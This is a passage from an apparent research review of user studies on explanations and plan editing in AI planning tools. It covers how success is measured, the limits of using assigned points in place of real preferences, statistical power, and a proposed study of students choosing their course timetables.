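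Control over execution helped most with the trip to Japan, where people could reject the wrong itinerary. The share of correct results rose from 3–6 per cent to 22–23 per cent. Averaged over all tasks, people with both kinds of control got 56 per cent of results correct and people with neither got 54 per cent, a difference that was not significant. In their separate analysis of execution, He and colleagues left out the plans that participants had made worse, which raises the 56 per cent figure to 58 and omits some of the damage from editing. People with more control also found the work more demanding and were less confident.

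Participants received no explanation of what was wrong with a plan. To repair the currency exchange, they had to remember from the tutorial that each step becomes one action, then notice that one step described two actions. He and colleagues suggest showing the predicted action beside each step during editing. This is the kind of explanation that would make checking easier, because a user who sees that a step will only buy euros can tell immediately that the sale of dollars is missing.

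Participants also couldn't return to the plan after execution had begun. One wanted to "plan, test, observe, back to planning", which is iterative planning. They would have easily noticed the errors in the trip to Japan during a trial run, but couldn't have found them in the plan.

### Better editing tools

*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026), by a different team despite the shared surname, tested whether better editing tools lead to better plans. Its system, AMBIPOM, divides a question among four agents, one each for coding, mathematics, web search and common sense. It displays the plan as a diagram, with boxes for the steps and arrows showing which results each step needs.

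Thirteen people from an industrial research laboratory used two versions, in an order that varied from person to person. In the basic version, they could comment on the whole plan or change individual boxes and arrows. The full version also let them comment on a selected part, and merge or split steps with a language model's help. With each version, they repaired plans for four questions, such as the average number of chapters in the *Harry Potter* books.

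Participants got 33 of 52 answers right (63.5 per cent) with the full version and 37 of 52 (71.2 per cent) with the basic one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Direct editing took less mental effort with the full version (3.9 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.4), but participants performed about 45 operations per task instead of 30. Both versions took about eight minutes.

In both versions, the finished plans contained nearly all the essential steps, scoring at least 2.8 out of 3, yet about a third of the final answers were wrong. He and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty was checking the plans and making the changes fit together, which faster editing doesn't solve. Participants checked intermediate results carefully at first but later accepted plausible ones without checking, apparently because they were tired. Their trust in the assisted edits grew over the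 same period. The participants were experienced users who had said beforehand that they usually verify language models' output.

A separate test without participants shows how changing one part of a plan can damage the rest. The researchers gave a language model broken plans with written instructions for repairing them. On mathematical problems, the revised plans led to the right answer 84 per cent of the time when the model rewrote the whole plan, 66 per cent when it was given the whole plan but rewrote only the selected part, and 55 per cent when it was given only that part. Rewriting only a part did protect the other steps from unwanted changes, so users have to choose between keeping those steps intact and getting a more coherent plan.

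This risk is smaller with the planners used for objective refinement, because the user edits goals instead of steps and the planner builds a new plan that is valid for the task as described. The parent can't break the plan by adding shopping, but she can still ask for the wrong goals, and the resulting plan will look as orderly as the right one. The agent studies suggest that people are poor at noticing problems in an orderly plan. However, their participants were looking for mistakes in how a fixed request was carried out, not checking whether the request had left out any of their own goals.

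The two studies also don't show what explanations would add. Everyone saw a plan, so neither study measures the effect of seeing one. *Plan-Then-Execute* measures the effect of being able to edit it, and the AMBIPOM study compares two sets of editing tools. To separate the effects of seeing a plan, editing it and having it explained, researchers could randomly assign people to five groups. One would see only the result, and the other four would see the plan, with or without the ability to edit it and with or without an explanation. If explanations are useful mainly for making corrections, they should help more in the groups that can edit the plan.

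## What the studies measure and what they miss

The goal-conflict studies measured success mainly by the number of assigned points that a participant's selection earned. In other studies, researchers counted correct judgements, iterations or questions, or asked participants about their satisfaction, trust and workload. These measures are useful, but none of them directly records whether a person's own objectives improved.

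### Points in place of preferences

Iterative planning exists because people can't fully state their preferences in advance. The goal-conflict studies, however, gave participants their preferences, as a number shown beside each goal. Eifler and Hoffmann conceded that this contradicts their own assumption, but they used points because crowd workers don't care which package a fictional truck delivers and would otherwise have no reason to prefer one plan to another. Points also let the researchers pay people for finding good plans. The people who do have preferences about such tasks are mostly experts, who are hard to recruit.

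Two years later, Eifler and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that known algorithms could find the best plan when the points are fixed. They defended the measure by arguing that participants have to understand how the goals depend on each other to score well. Schmalz and colleagues repeated this defence but noted that, in the intended use, people have to decide for themselves which goals they prefer.

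The task in the chat study by Fouilhé and colleagues requires little judgement once the points are known. The software could have found the best selection almost instantly by adding up the points in each of its stored correction sets and giving up the set with the lowest total. Only 19 of the 131 participants found that selection in a quarter of an hour.

The defence concerns what people need to understand, so showing that software could do the job doesn't refute it. But people can also score well without much understanding. Suppose each property in the example with two trucks and eleven properties is worth one point. A participant goes down the list, asks whether she can add each property to her selection, and adds it if the answer is yes. She can add properties 1 to 5, 10 and 11, but not 6 to 9. She scores seven points, the most any plan can achieve, without needing to know why any of the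 properties conflict.

She was lucky not to start with properties 6 and 8. Together they rule out five others, so the same procedure would have left her with six points. Someone who understood the conflicts could have predicted this. The defence is partly right, since understanding helps people avoid bad choices like this one, but a good score doesn't prove that they understood.

A more serious problem is that nobody has to reconsider any priorities. Suppose the match is worth three points, cooking two and shopping one, and three parents use the same tool:

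| What the parent does | Points | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps to her priorities and chooses the match and shopping | 4 | Content |
| Decides that a family dinner matters more and chooses cooking and shopping | 3 | Content |
| Gives up dinner because the tool said it clashed with the match | 4 | Wishes she had cooked |

Only the second parent refined her priorities, yet she gets the lowest score. The other two get the same score, although one of them regrets her choice.

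Scoring a plan by adding up points also assumes that each goal is worth the same whatever else is in the plan. In the chat study, Alice and Bob could each spend time in town with friends, and each outing was worth two points. A real parent might value the second outing much less if it meant another drive, or much more if it meant that neither child felt left out.

Graphs of scores over time are also limited because they show only the best score each participant has reached so far. They don't fall when someone abandons a good selection for a worse one. Fouilhé and colleagues also displayed the maximum possible score and told participants when they had reached it. A parent planning her own afternoon gets no such message and has to decide for herself when a plan is good enough.

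Assigned objectives are common outside planning too. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, a 2026 study of reward learning, participants watched three robot movements chosen under the true reward function. They then answered ten preference questions for each of two tasks. The researchers tested whether explanations improved the reward function the robot learned from these answers. This is a sensible test of communication, but the experimenters gave participants the preferences they were expressing.

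Scores based on assigned points provide evidence about one part of objective refinement. A parent can't sensibly choose between dinner and the match until she knows she can't do both. The higher scores in Parent's Afternoon suggest that conflict explanations help people find combinations that work, but they don't show what people would do with that information if the priorities were their own.

### Judgements, iterations and questions

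Sukkerd and colleagues asked participants whether a robot's route was the best for a given set of priorities. This is closer to objective refinement than a score is, because people who notice that the robot's priorities differ from the given ones have a reason to change its objective. A more demanding test would let participants change the robot's weights after rejecting a route, then check whether the next route suited them better.

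Iterations are easy to count, but the count is harder to interpret. A person may stop after three plans because an explanation showed her what she needed, or because she is bored. She may also use more iterations because the explanation gave her more to consider. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, gives the example of a drone that works more slowly when it has to explain itself to a user but is more likely to succeed. For the rover scientists, an extra half-hour of discussion could have been worthwhile if it led to a better day's work on Mars.

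Researchers who score only the final plan can also miss changes in what the person is asking for, as Zhang and colleagues' experiment with simulated travellers illustrates. Each agent could use ten units of feedback, one for each answer to a question or judgement of a plan. When agents showed plans outside the original request, the revised requests admitted more of the acceptable plans throughout. But after about four units, the planner stopped getting better at delivering an acceptable plan. A planner delivers only one plan, so once it has enough good ones to choose from, further improvements to the request may not show in the result.

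The number of questions is as ambiguous as the number of iterations, since people ask questions both when they are interested and when they are lost. Recording what the user did after each answer would be more informative. She might drop the goal she asked about, reword it, drop a different one, or change nothing. If she drops a goal and restores it two plans later, she may be weighing it up, and it would be worth asking her why.

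### Feeling that one understands

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes the goodness of an explanation from users' satisfaction with it. Independent judges can assess goodness with a checklist, for example by asking whether the explanation is clear and precise. Satisfaction is how well users feel they understand the system. An explanation can be good by the checklist and still not meet the needs of the person who asked for it.

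Researchers often cite such work when they need a questionnaire, so it matters how well the satisfaction scale was tested. Thirty-five people at a research meeting judged whether its questions were relevant. Eight volunteers then rated good and deliberately bad explanations of things like cruise control. The bad ones were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some false statements. The good explanations averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00, with a reported p-value below 0.08. The printed test statistic, 0.455, would give a p-value of about 0.5, so it is probably a misprint for 4.55. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that the scale is valid. The test is encouraging, but it shows at most that a few people could tell a reasonable explanation from a very poor one.

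Even a well-tested scale measures only a feeling. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, argue that almost any explanation makes people more satisfied than none. They taught chess tactics with three versions of a program that recommended moves. One gave no reasons. Another gave "placebic" explanations, which sound like reasons but add nothing, such as "This move is the most advantageous." The third gave explanations that people could use, such as that a move attacks the king and a rook at once. Participants practised on up to ten puzzles and then attempted five test puzzles. Shymanski and colleagues report that the experiment supports their argument but describe the research as still in progress.

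None of the goal-conflict studies had a placebo group, though one would be easy to add. When the planner finds no plan and participants ask why, the tool could answer "These goals cannot all be achieved together", which they already know. If they rated this answer almost as highly as a list of conflicts, the ratings of 6 out of 7 in the 2022 study would mean much less. Crowd workers are lay people, and *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) cites an earlier review which cautioned that lay people's satisfaction may not reflect the quality of an explanation.

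Hoffman and colleagues recommend testing understanding directly rather than assuming that good performance demonstrates it. They cite an experiment in which people controlled a simulated industrial process well although their understanding of it was limited or even wrong. They suggest giving 10 to 12 participants a separate test of understanding. If the results match performance, later studies can rely on performance alone. The goal-conflict studies reported no such check. Researchers could run a simple version by showing participants new selections of goals, without the tool, and asking whether each is achievable, how sure they are, and why.

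The same paper warns that explanations can suppress curiosity, for example by overwhelming people with detail. This could keep people from refining their objectives, and satisfaction ratings would not reveal the problem. If the parent gets a clear answer about the match and stops looking, she may be very satisfied and never discover that a ready-made meal would have solved her problem.

### Trust and workload

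*Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) argues that an explanation should increase trust only when more trust is justified. In the goal-conflict studies, trusting the tool's answers was always justified, so higher trust would have looked like a success whether or not participants could tell a reliable tool from an unreliable one.

To find out, researchers would have to include mistakes in the description that the planner uses. For example, they could show participants a map with a supermarket beside the pitch, leave the supermarket out of the description, and compare how many people notice the error with and without explanations. Hoffman and colleagues list a similar method for studying understanding, in which people look for errors in an explanation.

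Researchers usually measure workload with a questionnaire about mental effort, time pressure and similar demands. A lower rating is good if the explanation saved the parent from trying dozens of impossible selections, but less so if she stopped thinking about what she wanted and accepted the first combination that worked. A useful explanation could even make her afternoon harder to plan, because she learns that she has to choose between her children's match and a family dinner. If workload goes up, researchers need to know whether the explanation was hard to read or the choice was hard to make.

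### When is a changed goal an improvement?

Even if a study let people use their own priorities, and those given explanations changed their goals more often, this would not by itself show that the explanations helped. Zhang and colleagues say that people discover what they would accept only when they see options, and cite a 1998 review by Bettman, Luce and Payne, *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes*. The review makes the stronger claim that people often construct their preferences while choosing, so what they prefer depends partly on how they encounter the options.

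If the parent already prefers dinner without realising it, a good explanation helps her discover that. But if she constructs the preference on the spot, a different explanation might have led her to a different one, and a study may have no earlier preference to check the result against.

The best-known evidence that presentation affects choices comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). People chose between two programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600. When the outcomes were described as lives saved, 72 per cent preferred the programme that would save 200 for certain. When the outcomes were described as deaths, only 22 per cent preferred the same programme, under which 400 would die.

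Conflict explanations also frame the choice. Suppose two parents can't fit in both a match and dinner, and one parent's plan includes the match while the other's includes dinner. When each asks about the event missing from her plan, she learns that she would have to cancel the one she already has. The explanation therefore presents that event as a loss. If both parents keep what they started with, the planner's first plan may have determined their choices.

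Researchers could test for this by randomly choosing the first plan. Suppose 70 per cent of people who start with the match end up choosing it, compared with 40 per cent of those who start with dinner. The starting plan then accounts for a gap of 30 percentage points. If explanations reduce the gap to 10 points, people's choices depend less on which plan they happened to see first. This would be encouraging but not conclusive, since the gap would also shrink if the wording of the explanations pushed everyone towards the match.

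People can change what they select without changing their priorities. A parent who drops dinner because it clashes with the match may want dinner as much as before. A simple way to find out is to ask what she would do with an extra hour. If she would cook, she has changed only her selection. If she would do something else, her priorities may have changed, or she may have talked herself out of wanting something she couldn't have. Asking again on a day without a match would help separate these possibilities.

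A changed goal is probably an improvement if the person learned a relevant fact, would make the same choice under different wording, and still agrees with it later. None of these is enough alone. People can pay too much attention to a relevant fact because the software happened to mention it. They can also become attached to a bad choice, so their continued agreement is weaker evidence if they never saw what they gave up.

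### What a null result means

Several comparisons in this field found no significant difference, and how much that tells us depends on how large a difference the study could have detected. In the chat study, the average scores of the two groups differed by only 0.3 points. If we treat the reported spreads as standard deviations, the standard error of this difference is

√(4.3²/66 + 4.4²/65) ≈ 0.76

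The 95 per cent confidence interval is 0.3 ± 1.96 × 0.76, or roughly −1.2 to 1.8. For the study to have an 80 per cent chance of a significant result, the true difference would have to be about 2.1 points, or 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). If the chat improved scores by one point, the study had only about a one in four chance of detecting it. Detecting a one-point difference reliably would take about 300 people in each group.

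An activity such as shopping or mowing the grass is worth one point, and Bob's tennis training is worth two. The study could therefore easily have missed a benefit equal to one extra errand. Researchers who had decided beforehand that anything under two points was too small to matter could conclude that the interfaces were equivalent for their purposes, but if they cared about a single point, they would have to leave the question open.

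Smaller studies can detect only larger effects. The same calculation gives these approximate figures for other comparisons, in standard deviations:

| Comparison | People per group | Difference with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Chat and templates | 65–66 | 0.5 |
| Conflict explanations and none, each 2022 task | 50 | 0.6 |
| Chart and text list | about 28 | 0.7 |
| Returning users in Rovers, with and without explanations | 23–25 | 0.8 |

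Most of these comparisons could miss an effect of half a standard deviation, which social and behavioural researchers usually call medium-sized. A null result also applies only to the outcome measured. Two interfaces could lead to the same number of assigned points and still have quite different effects on someone deciding what she wants.

### Who took part, and in what

Planning researchers would prefer to test experts. Eifler and colleagues say that experts are especially hard to recruit for basic research, partly because the technology is still abstract and far from practical use. Explanations could help experts more or less than they help crowd workers. Someone who plans rover missions every day may already know most of the conflicts and learn little from a list. But she also has real priorities and, unlike crowd workers, can tell when the planner's description is wrong. Fouilhé and colleagues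 suspect that experts would ask more complex questions and so benefit more from a chat.

Crowd workers are novices at running a Mars rover. Their lack of expertise is less of an obstacle if they plan something of their own, such as an afternoon, because they know more about it than any researcher does.

The small number of tasks limits the conclusions. Everyone in the chat study planned the same day for Alice, Bob and their parent. Testing 10,000 participants would show very precisely which interface works better for that day, but not whether the result holds for a different family. The three tasks in the 2022 study gave three different patterns of results. A better design would generate many afternoons, with different numbers and sizes of conflicts, and give each participant a few at random.

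Preparing the answers in advance may also have made explanations look more useful than they would be in practice. Because the conflicts were already stored, asking a question took little time compared with waiting for another plan. In a fair comparison, participants would have to wait for both.

Stored answers also require a fixed list of goals, and participants in the chat study couldn't look at the plans either. They therefore couldn't notice an unpleasant detail in a plan and add a new goal in response.

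### A study with students' own timetables

Eifler and Hoffmann mentioned a task that would avoid many of these problems, in which students schedule their courses for the next term. Students have real preferences about their schedules, will have to follow them, and are easy for university researchers to recruit. Each student also has different courses and commitments, so a study would cover hundreds of tasks instead of one.

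Students would first write down what they want, such as a particular seminar, no classes before ten, or Fridays free for a job. The planner would propose complete timetables, and students could add, reword or drop goals at any time. A timetable involves no fuel and few sequences of actions, so the software could probably update the conflicts quickly enough after each change.

Researchers would randomly assign students to three groups. One would use the planner without explanations, another would get placebo answers, and the third would be told which goals conflict. The researchers would also randomise the first timetable each student saw, to measure how strongly it influenced the final choice. They would analyse all students in their assigned groups, including those who never asked a question.

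The main measurement would use timetables that the students hadn't seen while planning. Zhang and colleagues scored revised requests by recall, the share of acceptable plans that a request admits, and precision, the share of admitted plans that are acceptable. They also gave more weight to plans that the user would clearly accept or reject. Their simulated users had fixed preferences, but researchers can ask students which timetables they would accept. Suppose a student looks at 20 new timetables and would accept 8. Her final list of goals admits 6, including 4 of those 8. Her recall is 4/8, or 50 per cent, and her precision is 4/6, or 67 per cent. Higher figures would mean that her stated goals are closer to what she wants when she sees a real option.

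The participant's judgements may have changed, so she would rate some of the timetables without the tool, both before planning and a week afterwards. She would also give a reason whenever she changed a goal, such as learning that two goals conflict, noticing something unpleasant in a plan, changing her mind about what matters, or running out of patience. In a separate short test of her understanding, she would judge whether new combinations of goals are possible.

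The students would then register for their courses. Four weeks into the term and again at the end, researchers would ask whether they regretted their timetable and whether they would choose it again when shown an alternative they had rejected. The researchers would also record who had switched classes, since people may defend a choice in a questionnaire even after abandoning it.

If explanations reduced the share of students who regret their timetables from 30 to 20 per cent, researchers would need about 290 students per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, and more to allow for dropouts. Several universities could share a study this large. *Explainability in Focus*, by Stumpf, Teso and Daly, reports on a seminar about developing experimental designs that other researchers can reuse, and a timetable study would suit that purpose well.

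If students given explanations changed more goals but regretted their timetables just as often, the explanations would have influenced them without clearly helping. If they had fewer regrets but did no better on the unseen timetables, they might have found a better plan without learning to describe what they wanted. Some students would regret their choice for reasons no planner could foresee, such as a dull lecturer, but random assignment should spread such cases fairly evenly across the groups.
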